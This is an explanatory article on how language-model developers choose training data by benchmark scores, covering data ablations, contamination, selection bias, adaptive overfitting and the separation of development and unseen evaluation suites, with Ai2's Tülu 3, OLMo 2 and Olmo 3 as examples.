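# Development benchmarks and unseen evaluation suites in choosing training data for language models

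## How benchmark scores guide the choice of training data

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. It learns to do this from training data, which includes web pages, books, computer code, scientific papers and, increasingly, text generated by other language models. Developers have more of this material than they can use well, so they have to decide which sources to include, in what proportions, and when in training to use them. The data mix is the list of sources and the share of each.

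Developers compare mixes of training data by training a model on each, running the models on standard tests called benchmarks, and keeping the data that led to the higher scores. They do this because nobody can read trillions of words and tell which mix will give the better model. The benchmarks they consult while choosing make up the development suite. Some developers also set aside an unseen suite, a second group of benchmarks whose scores they don't look at until every choice is final. They use it to check whether the data improved the model's skills or mainly its results on the development suite.

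### The stages at which developers choose data

Developers train language models in stages, each with its own data. The terms below are those of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute that publishes its training data along with its models.

- Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across trillions of tokens, mostly from the web.
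- Midtraining is a short late phase of pretraining on a smaller, more selective mix, often rich in mathematics and code.
- In supervised finetuning, the model learns to imitate good responses to prompts of the kind users write.
- In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a judge preferred.
- In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own answers to tasks that a program can check, and only correct answers earn a reward.

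The stages differ enormously in how much computation they use. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining took 90 to 95% of the computation for OLMo 2, a family of Ai2 models, and midtraining took most of the rest. The later stages are small by comparison but involve just as many choices. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes Ai2's recipe for the last three stages, which combines 939,344 prompts from nineteen sources for supervised finetuning.

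### What a benchmark score is

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a metric is the rule that turns a model's answers into a number. In ARC-Easy, a benchmark of grade-school science, one question is about the main material of the Earth's core, and the answer choices are basalt, iron, magma and quartz. Its metric is accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right. Programming benchmarks need a different metric, commonly pass@10, which is the share of problems for which at least one of ten attempted programs passes the tests.

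A model that has only been pretrained continues text, so it may follow a question with another question instead of an answer. Evaluators therefore put a few solved examples before the test question, which makes a few-shot prompt. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a standard for running such tests, uses five fixed, hand-picked examples for each benchmark, all from that benchmark's training questions.

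The evaluator also has to choose how the model gives its answer. One way is to print the options with letters and check which letter the model produces. Another is to leave the options out, compute the probability the model assigns to each answer text, and take the highest, which works better for small models. These details can change scores a great deal. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, Gu and colleagues found published scores of 59.4 for Llama 2 13B and 60.2 for Llama 3 8B under one set-up, and 67.6 and 78.6 under another. A comparison of two data mixes is therefore not very informative unless both are tested the same way.

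### One data ablation, from candidate to decision

In a data ablation, researchers train the same model with and without a data source, or with different proportions of it, to see what the source contributes. The development of OLMo 2, for example, included such experiments.

After pretraining, the version with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) was poor at arithmetic word problems. Walsh and colleagues tracked this with 200 questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics, and the model answered 57 of them (28.5%) correctly. One possible remedy was TinyGSM, a collection of 11 million synthetic problems in the style of GSM8K, with answers written as Python code. The team prepared two versions of it. The first kept the code and noted the resulting value beside each line. For the second, another language model rewrote the annotated problems in ordinary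 language.

The team then tested each version with what they call a microanneal. They continued training the pretrained model on a mix of the candidate data and about the same amount of web text, while steadily lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) to zero, as in a real midtraining run. They scored the result on the 200 questions, and also on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, to check that the model had not lost general knowledge.

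The code version of TinyGSM lowered the mathematics score to 25.0%. The rewritten version raised it to 65.5%, and two copies of the rewritten data raised it to 70.0%. The MMLU score did not fall in any of these runs. So the rewritten TinyGSM went into the midtraining data, where its 6.5 billion tokens made up more than half of the mathematics portion.

This comparison has a weakness because its baseline was the model before the microanneal, so a gain could come from the extra training or the falling learning rate rather than from the candidate data. This is a minor concern for the mathematics score, which a longer run on the ordinary pretraining mix moved only from 28.5 to 27.0. But the same run raised the MMLU score from 59.8 to 61.8, slightly above the 61.4 reached with the single copy of rewritten TinyGSM, so the concern is larger there.

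Ai2 used a stricter test for its next family of models, described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). In the standard microanneal, the team trained one model on 5 billion tokens from the candidate source plus 5 billion of web text, trained another on 10 billion tokens of web text, and compared the two. For mathematics alone, the team ran 80 microanneals to test 25 candidate sources, of which it kept five.

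An ablation can also remove a source from a finished mix. When Lambert and colleagues removed the mathematics data from Tülu 3's finetuning mix, the 8-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score fell from 76.2 to 64.1.

### Why small models and averages stand in for the final model

Training the final model on each candidate mix would be the surest way to compare them, but it costs too much. Ettinger and colleagues report that training the first 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 processors, at an estimated cost of $2.75 million. That figure covers essentially one run of a recipe they had already developed on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. Training a finished model on each of ten candidate mixes would occupy the same cluster for about a year and a half.

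Microanneals avoid the problem for midtraining because they start from an existing model. The 19 that Walsh and colleagues ran used 130 billion tokens in total, less than three full midtraining runs for the 7-billion-parameter model. Developers choosing a pretraining mix have no such model to start from, so they train small proxy models from scratch to predict how a data choice will affect a large one.

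The simplest method is to train one proxy model per data mix, all of the same size, and assume that the mix that scores best will also do so at full scale. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) describes working at a single small scale as common practice and tests the assumption on 25 pretraining datasets. Rankings from models with 150 million parameters identified the better of two datasets in about 80% of comparisons, as judged by models with 1 billion parameters. That is good accuracy for so little compute, but even the 1-billion-parameter models were only a thirtieth of the size of the largest Olmo 3 model.

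For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used even smaller proxies and partly automated the search. They trained a swarm of proxies with 30 million parameters, each on 3 billion tokens in a different random mix, with about five proxies for every category of data. On the usual estimate that computation is proportional to parameters times tokens, training one proxy takes roughly a two-millionth of the computation needed to pretrain the 32-billion-parameter model. They scored every proxy, fitted a formula for each benchmark task that predicts the score from the proportions in the mix, and searched for the mix with the best predicted average, capping how often it could repeat any one category. Such a search optimises the benchmark average directly, rather than only providing evidence for a human decision.

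Very small models may only be able to guess at benchmark questions. They will then score about 25% on four-option questions whatever their training data, so accuracy can't be used to compare data mixes. The Olmo 3 team therefore evaluated its small proxy models in bits per byte, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. Lower is better, and the value can fall well before the model starts choosing the right option. Magnusson and colleagues also found that metrics based on answer probabilities were at least as good as accuracy for making decisions from small-scale experiments.

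Developers also rely on averages because scores on single benchmarks are noisy. Two models trained on the same data from different random starting points will score slightly differently on any one benchmark, and the difference between two data mixes is often no larger. Averaging over several benchmarks reduces this noise. It also suits developers' aims, since they usually add a source to improve "code" or "mathematics" rather than one particular test. Ettinger and colleagues grouped their benchmarks by capability. Lambert and colleagues took an unweighted average of all the scores in Tülu 3's development suite. With twelve scores in that average, a gain of twelve points on one benchmark raises it as much as a gain of one point on every benchmark.

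### Contamination and decontamination

All of this assumes that the model has not seen the benchmark questions before the test. But public benchmarks are on the web, so a web crawl can collect them. Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions or answers in the training data, which lets a model score well by recalling the answers. Decontamination removes training examples that overlap with benchmark questions.

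Lambert and colleagues measured overlap between training data and benchmarks by looking for runs of eight consecutive tokens that appeared in both a training prompt and a test question. They counted a test question as overlapping when more than half of its tokens lay in runs shared with a single training example. They counted a dataset as contaminated when it overlapped with more than 2% of the questions in any benchmark. NuminaMath-TIR, a collection of mathematics problems, lost 11.3% of its examples because of overlap with MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics.

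The method catches copies and near-copies, such as a problem with only the numbers changed. Paraphrases are harder to catch. The team also tried comparing texts by meaning, but found it difficult to tell a reworded test question from a text that only resembled one.

Decontamination also does not prevent developers from fitting training data to a benchmark, and better matching would not change this. Many benchmarks come with training questions that anyone may use, and developers write new data modelled on them. Walsh and colleagues made 7,924 problems by replacing the numbers in GSM8K training questions. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues generated 100 new problems from each of the 7,500 training examples in MATH. None of this leaks the test, but the resulting data closely follows the style of one benchmark.

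### From splitting examples to splitting benchmarks

Machine learning developers have long divided their examples into three parts to avoid judging a model on the data that shaped it. They train the model on the training data, compare versions of it on the validation data, and use the test data only at the end, to estimate how well the chosen version will do on new examples.

Walsh and colleagues applied the idea within GSM8K. They added its training questions to the midtraining data. Of its 1,319 test questions, they used the 200 that appeared in the TinyGSM experiment to guide decisions and kept the other 1,119 for the final score.

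For language models in general, this safeguard is weaker than it sounds. Developers often look at the "test" part of a benchmark every week. The standard by Gu and colleagues, which is meant for use during development as well as in published results, uses the test questions wherever their answers are public. Even when a benchmark is divided carefully, both parts contain the same kind of problem, worded in the same style and with the same answer format, so data that improves scores on the 200 GSM8K questions will very likely improve them on the other 1,119. A good score on the larger group is evidence that the gain was not a fluke of 200 particular questions, but it is weak evidence of ability at mathematics in any other form.

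The remedy is to assign each whole benchmark to either the development suite or the unseen suite, rather than splitting the questions within a benchmark. Tülu 3, for instance, tests mathematics with MATH in its development suite and with DeepMind Mathematics in its unseen suite.

1. List the skills the model should have, and for each one pick a benchmark for the development suite and a different benchmark for the unseen suite.
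2. Fix the prompts and metrics, and remove training data that overlaps with either suite.
3. Choose data, methods and checkpoints (saved versions of the model) by development scores alone.
4. Once those choices are final, run the model on the unseen suite.
5. Publish both sets of scores, and state which benchmarks belonged to which suite.

Ai2 explicitly separated development benchmarks from unseen evaluation suites in Tülu 3, and then in OLMo 2 and Olmo 3. Walsh and colleagues want this separation to become standard practice for all model developers.

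## How choosing data by benchmark score produces overfitting

When adding a source to the data mix raises the development score, the model has often become better at the skill behind the benchmark. But the score can also rise through luck, through practice at one kind of question, or because the training data contained the answers. A data mix overfits the development suite to the extent that its gains have these other causes.

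### Four reasons why a development score rises

The developer hopes the model will become more skilled. A model that has learned to work with percentages can use them in any test, so the gain should appear on new questions and other benchmarks.

Selection bias is the upward error in a data mix's benchmark score that arises when a developer chooses the mix because of that score. Every score on a limited set of questions is partly luck. The highest-scoring mix has probably been luckier than most, and that luck will not carry over to new questions.

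A benchmark-specific gain is repeatable, but it does not extend to other tests of the same skill. The model may have become better at choosing among lettered options, or at a type of problem that one benchmark uses a lot. Some benchmarks also draw their tasks from a fixed list, which training data can cover. Tülu 3 reports this for IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys constraints such as word limits.

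Contamination raises a score through recalled answers.

The table shows what would happen to each kind of gain if the developer tested the same model again.

| Cause of the rise | Fresh questions from the same benchmark | A different benchmark for the same skill |
|---|---|---|
| Better skill | The gain remains | The gain remains, though its size may differ |
| Selection bias | The gain disappears | The gain disappears |
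| Benchmark-specific gain | The gain remains | The gain shrinks or disappears, if the format and question types differ |
| Contamination | The gain disappears, if the questions are new to the model | The gain disappears, unless this benchmark has leaked too |

Fresh questions from the same benchmark expose selection bias and contamination but not a benchmark-specific gain, which is why splitting the questions within GSM8K was a weak safeguard. A different benchmark can expose all three, but not always. For example, if both benchmarks use lettered options, a model that has only learned to pick letters will do better on both.

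The rewritten TinyGSM data added 37 points to OLMo 2's GSM8K score, which is too large a gain to plausibly be luck. But TinyGSM imitates GSM8K, so we can't tell from the score alone how much of the gain comes from better arithmetic and how much from familiarity with that style of problem.

### How large selection bias can get

Suppose a developer tests k data mixes that are in fact equally good. Each measured score is the true score plus a random error. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation s. Since the developer picks the highest score, the winner's excess is the largest of the k errors. Call it M, and write E for an expected value. For any positive number t,

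exp(t·E[M]) ≤ E[exp(t·M)] ≤ k·exp(t²s²/2).

The left inequality holds because the exponential function curves upwards, so the average of its values is at least its value at the average. For the right one, take exp(t × error) for each of the k mixes. All k terms are positive, so the largest can't exceed their sum, and each has the expected value exp(t²s²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

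E[M] ≤ (ln k)/t + t·s²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln k)/s, and the bound is then

E[M] ≤ s√(2 ln k).

The bound grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 20 mixes to 400 raises it by only 41%. It shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proves that some error of this order is unavoidable. With k candidates and n test questions, no method of estimating the best score so far can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log k/n), even if all the candidates are fixed in advance.

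For a benchmark scored by accuracy, s is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the true accuracy. With 1,000 questions and an accuracy of 50%, s is about 1.6 points, and the bound for 20 mixes is 3.9 points. The exact expected value of the largest of 20 normal errors is 1.87 times s, or about 3 points. So if a developer tests 20 mixes that all have a true accuracy of 50%, the winner will typically score around 53% on the benchmark and around 50% on 1,000 new questions.

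This assumes independent errors, but the errors are correlated because all the mixes are scored on the same questions. If the benchmark contains many easy questions, every mix scores higher. The part of the error that all the mixes share moves every score equally, so it doesn't affect which mix wins. The part specific to each mix has a standard deviation of s√(1−ρ), where ρ is the correlation between errors. At a correlation of 0.75 that is half of s, so the winner's score is only about 1.5 points too high.

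Averaging over several benchmarks reduces the excess further. If twelve such benchmarks had independent errors, their average would have less than a third of the noise of a single benchmark, and the excess of 1.5 points would fall below half a point. The excess is much larger on small benchmarks. On 200 questions, s can reach 3.5 points, and the best of 19 equally good mixes (the number of microanneals the OLMo 2 team ran) could score about 6.5 points too high if the errors were independent. Randomness in training also adds to s, and some benchmarks are noisier than others, as the Olmo 3 team found.

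The winning mix's score is inflated less when that mix really is better than the rest, since it would usually win without luck. When luck decides a close choice, the developer loses little because the mixes were nearly equal. The main harm is that the reported score is too high.

### What adaptive choices add

The derivation assumes that the developer fixed all the candidates before seeing any scores. In practice, developers use the results to design the next mix, often for months. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) examines how this affects a holdout set (test data). Once earlier scores have influenced what gets tested next, the model is no longer independent of the holdout set, and the usual confidence intervals don't apply.

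Blum and Hardt give an extreme example, which they call the boosting attack. A contestant who knows nothing about the subject takes a true-or-false test with 1,000 hidden answers. The contestant submits 500 answer sheets filled in at random and sees the score of each. About half score above 50% by luck. The contestant keeps those and answers each question the way most of them do. Each of these sheets is slightly more accurate than chance, and combining them by majority vote adds up these slight advantages.

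By a rough calculation, the final sheet will score about 65%, and the best single sheet of the 500 would score about 55%. Both would score 50% on new questions. With only 20 sheets, the attack gains hardly anything over picking the best one, because the error from the attack grows with √(k/n) and the error from simple selection grows only with √((log k)/n). Blum and Hardt simulated the attack, using 4,000 of 12,000 hidden labels for the public score. The attack's score was strongly biased on those 4,000 labels and no better than chance on the other 8,000.

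A developer who combines every data source that seemed to help is doing something similar, but far less effectively, because each source changes thousands of answers together and nobody can control them individually.

Both papers propose ways to limit overfitting by giving out less information. Thresholdout, a version of Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout, compares a result on the training set with the corresponding result on the holdout set. If the two are close, the analyst only gets a confirmation. If they differ, the analyst gets a value with noise added. The number of questions Thresholdout can answer reliably grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the analyst doesn't overfit too many times.

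Blum and Hardt's Ladder, designed for competition leaderboards, publishes a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. Contestants therefore learn almost nothing from small lucky improvements and can't accumulate them. With k submissions and n test questions, the worst-case error is on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which barely depends on k. A second version sets the margin automatically, based on how much the new submission and the previous best differ from question to question.

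The Ladder may also help explain why overfitting is often mild even when no such mechanism is used. Blum and Hardt point out that analysts who only check whether their latest attempt scores well above the previous best are in effect already following the Ladder. A team that replaces its data mix only after a clear gain in one average score would be doing the same.

But data teams usually look at more than one average. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that the explanation becomes weaker when there are several scores. A mix can set a record for code without setting one for mathematics, so there are many more records, and each reveals something about the test questions. With a fixed number of criteria, the number of test questions needed for reliable results still grows only with log k. If the number of criteria grows in proportion to log k,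 the worst case requires on the order of √k questions, as many as if the developer could see every score.

They also tried an attack on four collections of language-model benchmarks. The attack combined two existing models, using random rules to decide which one answered each question, and then built a final combination by majority vote. When the attacker saw only new records in the overall average, the final combination ranked first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 48.5% of trials on average. This rose to 95.2% when the attacker saw the per-task scores of every combination that no earlier submission had beaten on every task.

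These attacks used 2,048 or 32,768 submissions, whereas the Olmo 3 team ran 80 microanneals for mathematics. Normal data teams also don't try to exploit random errors. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes this problem. The result makes the Ladder somewhat less reassuring, but it doesn't show that data teams are overfitting in this way.

### Why test sets have survived years of reuse

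The direct evidence from image classification is fairly reassuring. Researchers had tuned models for years on the same test images from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for both, following the original collection process as closely as they could, and ran existing models on them.

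Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, summarise the results. On the new test sets, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points for ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points for CIFAR-10, but the models kept their ranking, and the old and new scores lay close to a straight line. If years of tuning had produced gains only on the old test sets, the models with the highest old scores should have lost much of their lead. A better explanation than overfitting is that the new images differed slightly from the old ones and were harder. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) likewise reports that improvements on the original test sets largely transferred to the new ones.

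Machine learning competitions provide similar evidence. Kaggle, a company that hosts them, divides the hidden test examples into one part for the public leaderboard and another for the final ranking. Contestants can tune to the first part but don't see their scores on the second until the end. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined more than a hundred competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. According to Allouah and Duchi, there was little evidence of severe overfitting from ordinary use of the leaderboard.

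Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect in a controlled experiment. In each search, they trained 30 models with random hyperparameters, which are settings the developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. They picked the model with the best score on validation data and the model with the best score on the test data, then compared the two on the test data. They ran 30 searches for each of eight model designs on each of five benchmarks, training 36,000 models in total.

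On CIFAR-10, choosing by test score raised the reported accuracy by only 0.08 to 0.18 points. On MRPC, a much smaller test of recognising paraphrases, the increase was 1.0 to 1.6 points. The eight designs kept the same order on CIFAR-10, and one neighbouring pair swapped places on MRPC. When the team tested its selected CIFAR-10 models on one of the new test sets from 2019, the advantage from choosing by test score did not carry over, as expected from selection bias.

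The increase was so small partly because the candidates were not equally good. In 48% of the CIFAR-10 searches, the same setting won on both the validation and the test data, so there was no excess. Another explanation is that models trained on the same benchmark tend to make the same mistakes, so k candidates behave like a much smaller number. A third is that tasks with many possible answers are harder to exploit than true-or-false questions.

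Fregonara and colleagues only tested random searches of limited size, with 30 settings in the main experiment and 100 in a follow-up. They didn't test people who adjust their next attempt after each result, or a whole field reusing the same questions for years. The ImageNet and Kaggle results do cover those conditions, and they agree with Fregonara's. In practice, selection bias is usually a point or two, and less on large test sets.

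All of this evidence, however, comes from new test examples of the same kind as the originals. The new ImageNet photographs were collected to resemble the old ones, and the two parts of a Kaggle test set come from a single collection. A model that had learned some peculiarity of ImageNet photographs would keep its advantage on new photographs gathered in the same way. These studies would have detected any large selection bias, but they could have missed a gain specific to the benchmark.

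The developers in these studies also had fewer ways to fit the benchmark, because they mostly changed model designs and settings while the training examples stayed the same. Someone choosing data for a language model can add millions of examples that resemble the benchmark questions, which is a far more direct way to raise the score. The low overfitting found in image classification is therefore weak evidence that overfitting will be low when developers choose training data by benchmark score.

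### New problems for mathematics and code

Researchers first looked for overfitting in language models by writing new test questions. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of new problems that match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Several model families scored lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, but the strongest models of the time showed little drop.

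A lower score on GSM1k than on GSM8K is evidence of contamination, or possibly of selection bias. But GSM1k imitates GSM8K so closely that a model that does equally well on both could still have gains that don't extend to less similar tests. The finding is also dated. By May 2025 the best GSM8K score on HELM-lite, a public leaderboard covering ten tasks, was 95.6%, which leaves little room to measure improvement.

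Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, show how high a model can score through contamination alone. They trained very small models, with fewer than 250 million parameters, directly on HELM-lite's test questions. One scored 89.7% on MMLU, above every model on the leaderboard, but less than 3% on each of the other nine tasks. Some of those tasks are multiple-choice, where guessing should score far higher, so this model had memorised answers without even learning how to take such a test. This was a deliberate worst case. Ordinary contamination, which affects some of the questions in a model that also has real skill, is much harder to notice.

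Contamination is especially hard to prevent in code. Developers have long judged models' programming ability by HumanEval and MBPP, two public sets of short Python problems. Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024), in *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, searched public code on GitHub for the HumanEval problems and found each one at least 43 times. Standard decontamination looks for matching text, so it can miss a copied program whose variables have been renamed. The problems can also enter training data when outside users test a commercial model on HumanEval, because the company may collect those conversations and later train on them.

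Synthetic data is another route, and the one most relevant to data selection. Matton and colleagues at the AI company Cohere found that many problems in evol-instruct, a popular synthetic dataset with 110,000 programming prompts, closely resembled HumanEval problems. They suggest that test problems may have leaked into the process that generated the data, or that there may be so few short, self-contained programming exercises that a large dataset will cover most of them.

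The researchers then wrote a new benchmark, Less Basic Python Problems (LBPP), with 161 problems in the same format. Annotators with experience in programming competitions invented problems that a strong Cohere model could not solve. They could take ideas from textbooks not freely available online, but could not copy exercises from the web or from a language model. Reviewers rejected about a third of the proposals as unoriginal, too easy or ambiguous.

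All 28 models in the comparison did worse on LBPP than on either public benchmark. The lower scores are weak evidence of overfitting, because LBPP's problems are harder by design. Changes in ranking are a little more informative. Mistral Large came first on HumanEval with 92% but fifth on LBPP with 50%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from third on HumanEval with 88% to first on LBPP with 64%. Overall, though, LBPP scores correlated strongly with scores on the public benchmarks.

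In one data ablation, which is closer to the decisions a data team makes, Matton and colleagues added evol-instruct to the finetuning data of a Cohere model. Its HumanEval score rose by 9% and its MBPP score by 2%, but its LBPP score did not change. A developer looking only at HumanEval would have concluded that the dataset clearly improved programming and kept it.

The result fits both contamination and a benchmark-specific gain. A more innocent explanation is that training on simple problems may help only with simple problems. LBPP has 161 problems, so a score of around 35% has a standard deviation of nearly 4 points, and a small gain could easily have gone undetected. Still, the largest gain was clearly on the benchmark most similar to the dataset.

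### Training on the test task

Training a model on the kind of task that a benchmark uses can raise its benchmark score, even when none of the questions leak. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. Developers do it openly when they add questions with answers to the pretraining data. They may also do it unintentionally when they choose pretraining data by running ablations on benchmarks. If text in a question-and-answer format raises the MMLU score, developers using these ablations will favour that text whether or not it teaches the model any facts. According to the paper, Google and Meta chose data for Gemma and Llama 3 through extensive ablations of this kind.

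To estimate the effect, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 pretrained models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They split the models into those trained before November 2023, about when developers began to report such practices, and those trained after. Newer models tend to use more computation, so the researchers fitted a curve relating accuracy to pretraining computation and measured how far the newer models lay above the older ones. For the same computation, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

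The team then finetuned every model on the same task data, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards, the difference between newer and older models was half a point on each benchmark and no longer statistically significant. The older models had gained far more from the extra training, presumably because the newer ones had already trained on similar data.

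Two further experiments support that explanation. In one, the team finetuned only some copies of the older models. These copies outscored the others by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, roughly the lead that the newer models had shown.

The other experiment changed the format of the questions. Without the answer options in the prompt, newer models had almost no lead on ARC-Challenge or on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. With lettered options, they led by 11 to 12 points on the same questions. On MMLU, their lead was about 7 points with lettered options and less than 1 point without them.

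Contamination is an unlikely explanation, because recalled answers would probably have helped in both formats. The newer models had become better at answering lettered questions, but there was little sign that they knew more. Testing them on new MMLU questions in the usual format would not have shown that the gain was specific to the benchmark.

These models are all from 2024 or earlier. No developer ran the comparison as a planned experiment, so newer and older models may differ in other ways. The proposed correction is to give every model the same finetuning before the test, but *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) points out that the outcome can depend heavily on which finetuning data the evaluator picks, and that suitable data doesn't always exist. For example, MMLU tests general knowledge, but its standard training questions are mostly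 reading comprehension.

The GSM8K result is less clearly a case of overfitting. Practising word problems is an ordinary way to learn arithmetic, whereas learning to pick the letter of a multiple-choice answer is useful for little besides tests. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues treat training on the test task as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. The 19-point lead could reflect real mathematical skill, familiarity with one style of problem, or some of each, and only a mathematics test in another style could distinguish these explanations.

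## What makes an evaluation suite unseen

The questions in an unseen suite are usually public, and other developers may have tested their models on them for years. "Unseen" refers only to the scores. That still leaves a lot open, so a developer who calls a suite unseen should be able to answer three questions:

1. Who has not seen the scores?
2. Which decisions did the scores not influence?
3. At what level do the two suites differ: the questions, the question format, the benchmark or the skill?

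Lambert and colleagues did not look at their models' scores on the unseen suite while developing Tülu 3. They wanted to use the suite to check their decisions about data mixes, algorithms and hyperparameters. It tests the same skills as the development suite, but with different benchmarks. Ai2's papers on OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 call such benchmarks "held-out".

### People, programs and decisions

A suite that one developer keeps unseen may be another's development suite. Lambert and colleagues compared Ai2's Tülu 3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct and Nous Research's Hermes 3. They don't know whether either company used GPQA, MMLU-Pro, AGIEval, DeepMind Mathematics or BigCodeBench during development. Those are five of the seven benchmarks in Tülu 3's unseen suite. If either company used any of them, its scores may be too high relative to Tülu 3's, so the unseen suite is better evidence about whether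 Ai2's choices overfit to its development benchmarks than about which model is best.

Any benchmark that an automated search uses to choose training data belongs to the development suite, even if no person looks at the results, because a search like the one for Olmo 3's pretraining mix can fit the mix to the benchmark.

An unseen suite's scores should not influence development decisions, but influence is hard to observe. A developer who sees a score might ignore it, or might examine one data source more closely the following week. Access to the scores is much easier to control. Walsh and colleagues and Ettinger and colleagues both report that they did not run their base models (models before any finetuning) on the held-out benchmarks before release, with a partial exception for GSM8K in OLMo 2.

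The developer also has to specify which decisions a benchmark is unseen for, because each training stage has its own. If a team never consults a benchmark during pretraining but consults it every day during finetuning, the benchmark is unseen for the choice of pretraining data but not for the choice of finetuning data.

### Levels of difference

The two suites can differ in several ways:

- **Questions.** Both suites draw on one benchmark but use different questions from it, as with the two parts of the GSM8K test set in OLMo 2.
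- **Format.** The content stays the same but the model has to answer in another way. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues made multiple-choice versions of five benchmarks that normally ask for short written answers. They used both versions in development, but a developer could equally withhold one.
- **Benchmark.** Different authors wrote different problems for the same skill, as with MATH and DeepMind Mathematics.
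- **Skill.** The unseen benchmark tests something the developer was not trying to improve.

The more an unseen suite differs from the development benchmarks, the more kinds of benchmark-specific gain it can expose, but the harder a disappointing result is to interpret. If a model improves on 200 GSM8K questions and not on the other 1,119, luck is almost the only explanation. If it improves on MATH and not on DeepMind Mathematics, it may have overfitted to MATH, or it may have learned algebra when the other test mostly covers something else. A poor score on a skill that nobody worked on is not a sign of overfitting, though it can show that the new data did some damage.

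### How Tülu 3 pairs its benchmarks

Tülu 3 mostly uses the benchmark level, with separate benchmarks for each skill.

| Skill | Development suite | Unseen suite |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU, PopQA, TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro, GPQA |
| Reasoning | BigBenchHard, DROP | AGIEval English |
| Mathematics | MATH, GSM8K | DeepMind Mathematics |
| Coding | HumanEval, HumanEval+ | BigCodeBench |
| Following precise instructions | IFEval | IFEval-OOD |
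| Responding to general requests | AlpacaEval 2 | HREF |
| Safety | Average of six benchmarks | None |

Some of these pairs are much closer than others. MMLU-Pro is an extended version of MMLU with ten answer options instead of four. GPQA is also multiple-choice, but it is further from MMLU because it consists of very difficult questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. HREF, which the team built for this purpose, tests responses to human-written requests, much as AlpacaEval 2 does.

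The two reasoning benchmarks match less closely. BigBenchHard collects reasoning problems that were difficult for language models, while AGIEval English consists of eight sets of exam questions, including law school admission tests, an English reading test and two sets of mathematics problems. Extra mathematics data could therefore raise the unseen reasoning score, which comes from AGIEval English, without improving the kind of reasoning that BigBenchHard tests.

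The unseen suite also has gaps, with seven scores against twelve in the development suite. For example, PopQA tests knowledge of obscure people and things, and no unseen benchmark tests quite the same thing. If the team had chosen data that helped with PopQA's questions but not with other obscure facts, the unseen suite would probably not have shown it. For coding, the team used only the 148 hardest of BigCodeBench's 1,140 problems. Each is worth about 0.7 points, so a difference of a point or two means little.

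### Why the unseen suite has its own prompts

Prompts and scoring rules can also fit a model too closely. During development, models often ignored the required answer format for MATH, so Lambert and colleagues began to accept answers in any of three forms, which sometimes raised scores by up to 10 points. The change was reasonable, since a correct answer in the wrong format is still correct. But it shows how a team can gradually adapt a development benchmark to the models it happens to be testing.

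The team designed the unseen suite's prompts in a separate process and tried to match how people use a chatbot. People rarely begin by showing the model several solved problems as if they were earlier turns in a conversation, so the unseen prompts give clear instructions, ask for brief reasoning and specify how to state the final answer. In the development suite, the GSM8K prompt includes eight solved examples and the MATH prompt includes four. The DeepMind Mathematics prompt, in the unseen suite, has no worked solutions. It explains the notation, such as "x**2" for a square, and gives three sample answers for each of the 56 problem categories.

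The team developed these prompts on "exploratory models", finetuned models older than Tülu 3. It first tried the new style on some development benchmarks and found that scores generally did not fall and often rose. It kept the original development prompts and used the new style only for the unseen suite. It also read the exploratory models' answers to refine the rules for extracting and checking answers.

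The choice of prompt greatly affected scores on DeepMind Mathematics. The exploratory model Qwen 2.5 7B scored 21.2 with a prompt that used solved examples and 54.7 with the new one, and Llama 3.1 8B went from 20.0 to 39.4. A team that picked the prompt after seeing its own new model's results could have raised the score far more than most data choices would. Ai2 doesn't seem to have picked a prompt to favor its own recipe, since all three models from the earlier Tülu 2 recipe did worse with the new prompt, and one fell from 21.7 to 13.6. The choice mattered much less on MMLU-Pro, where the new prompt gave results within about 3 points of those from the prompt Meta used for Llama 3.1.

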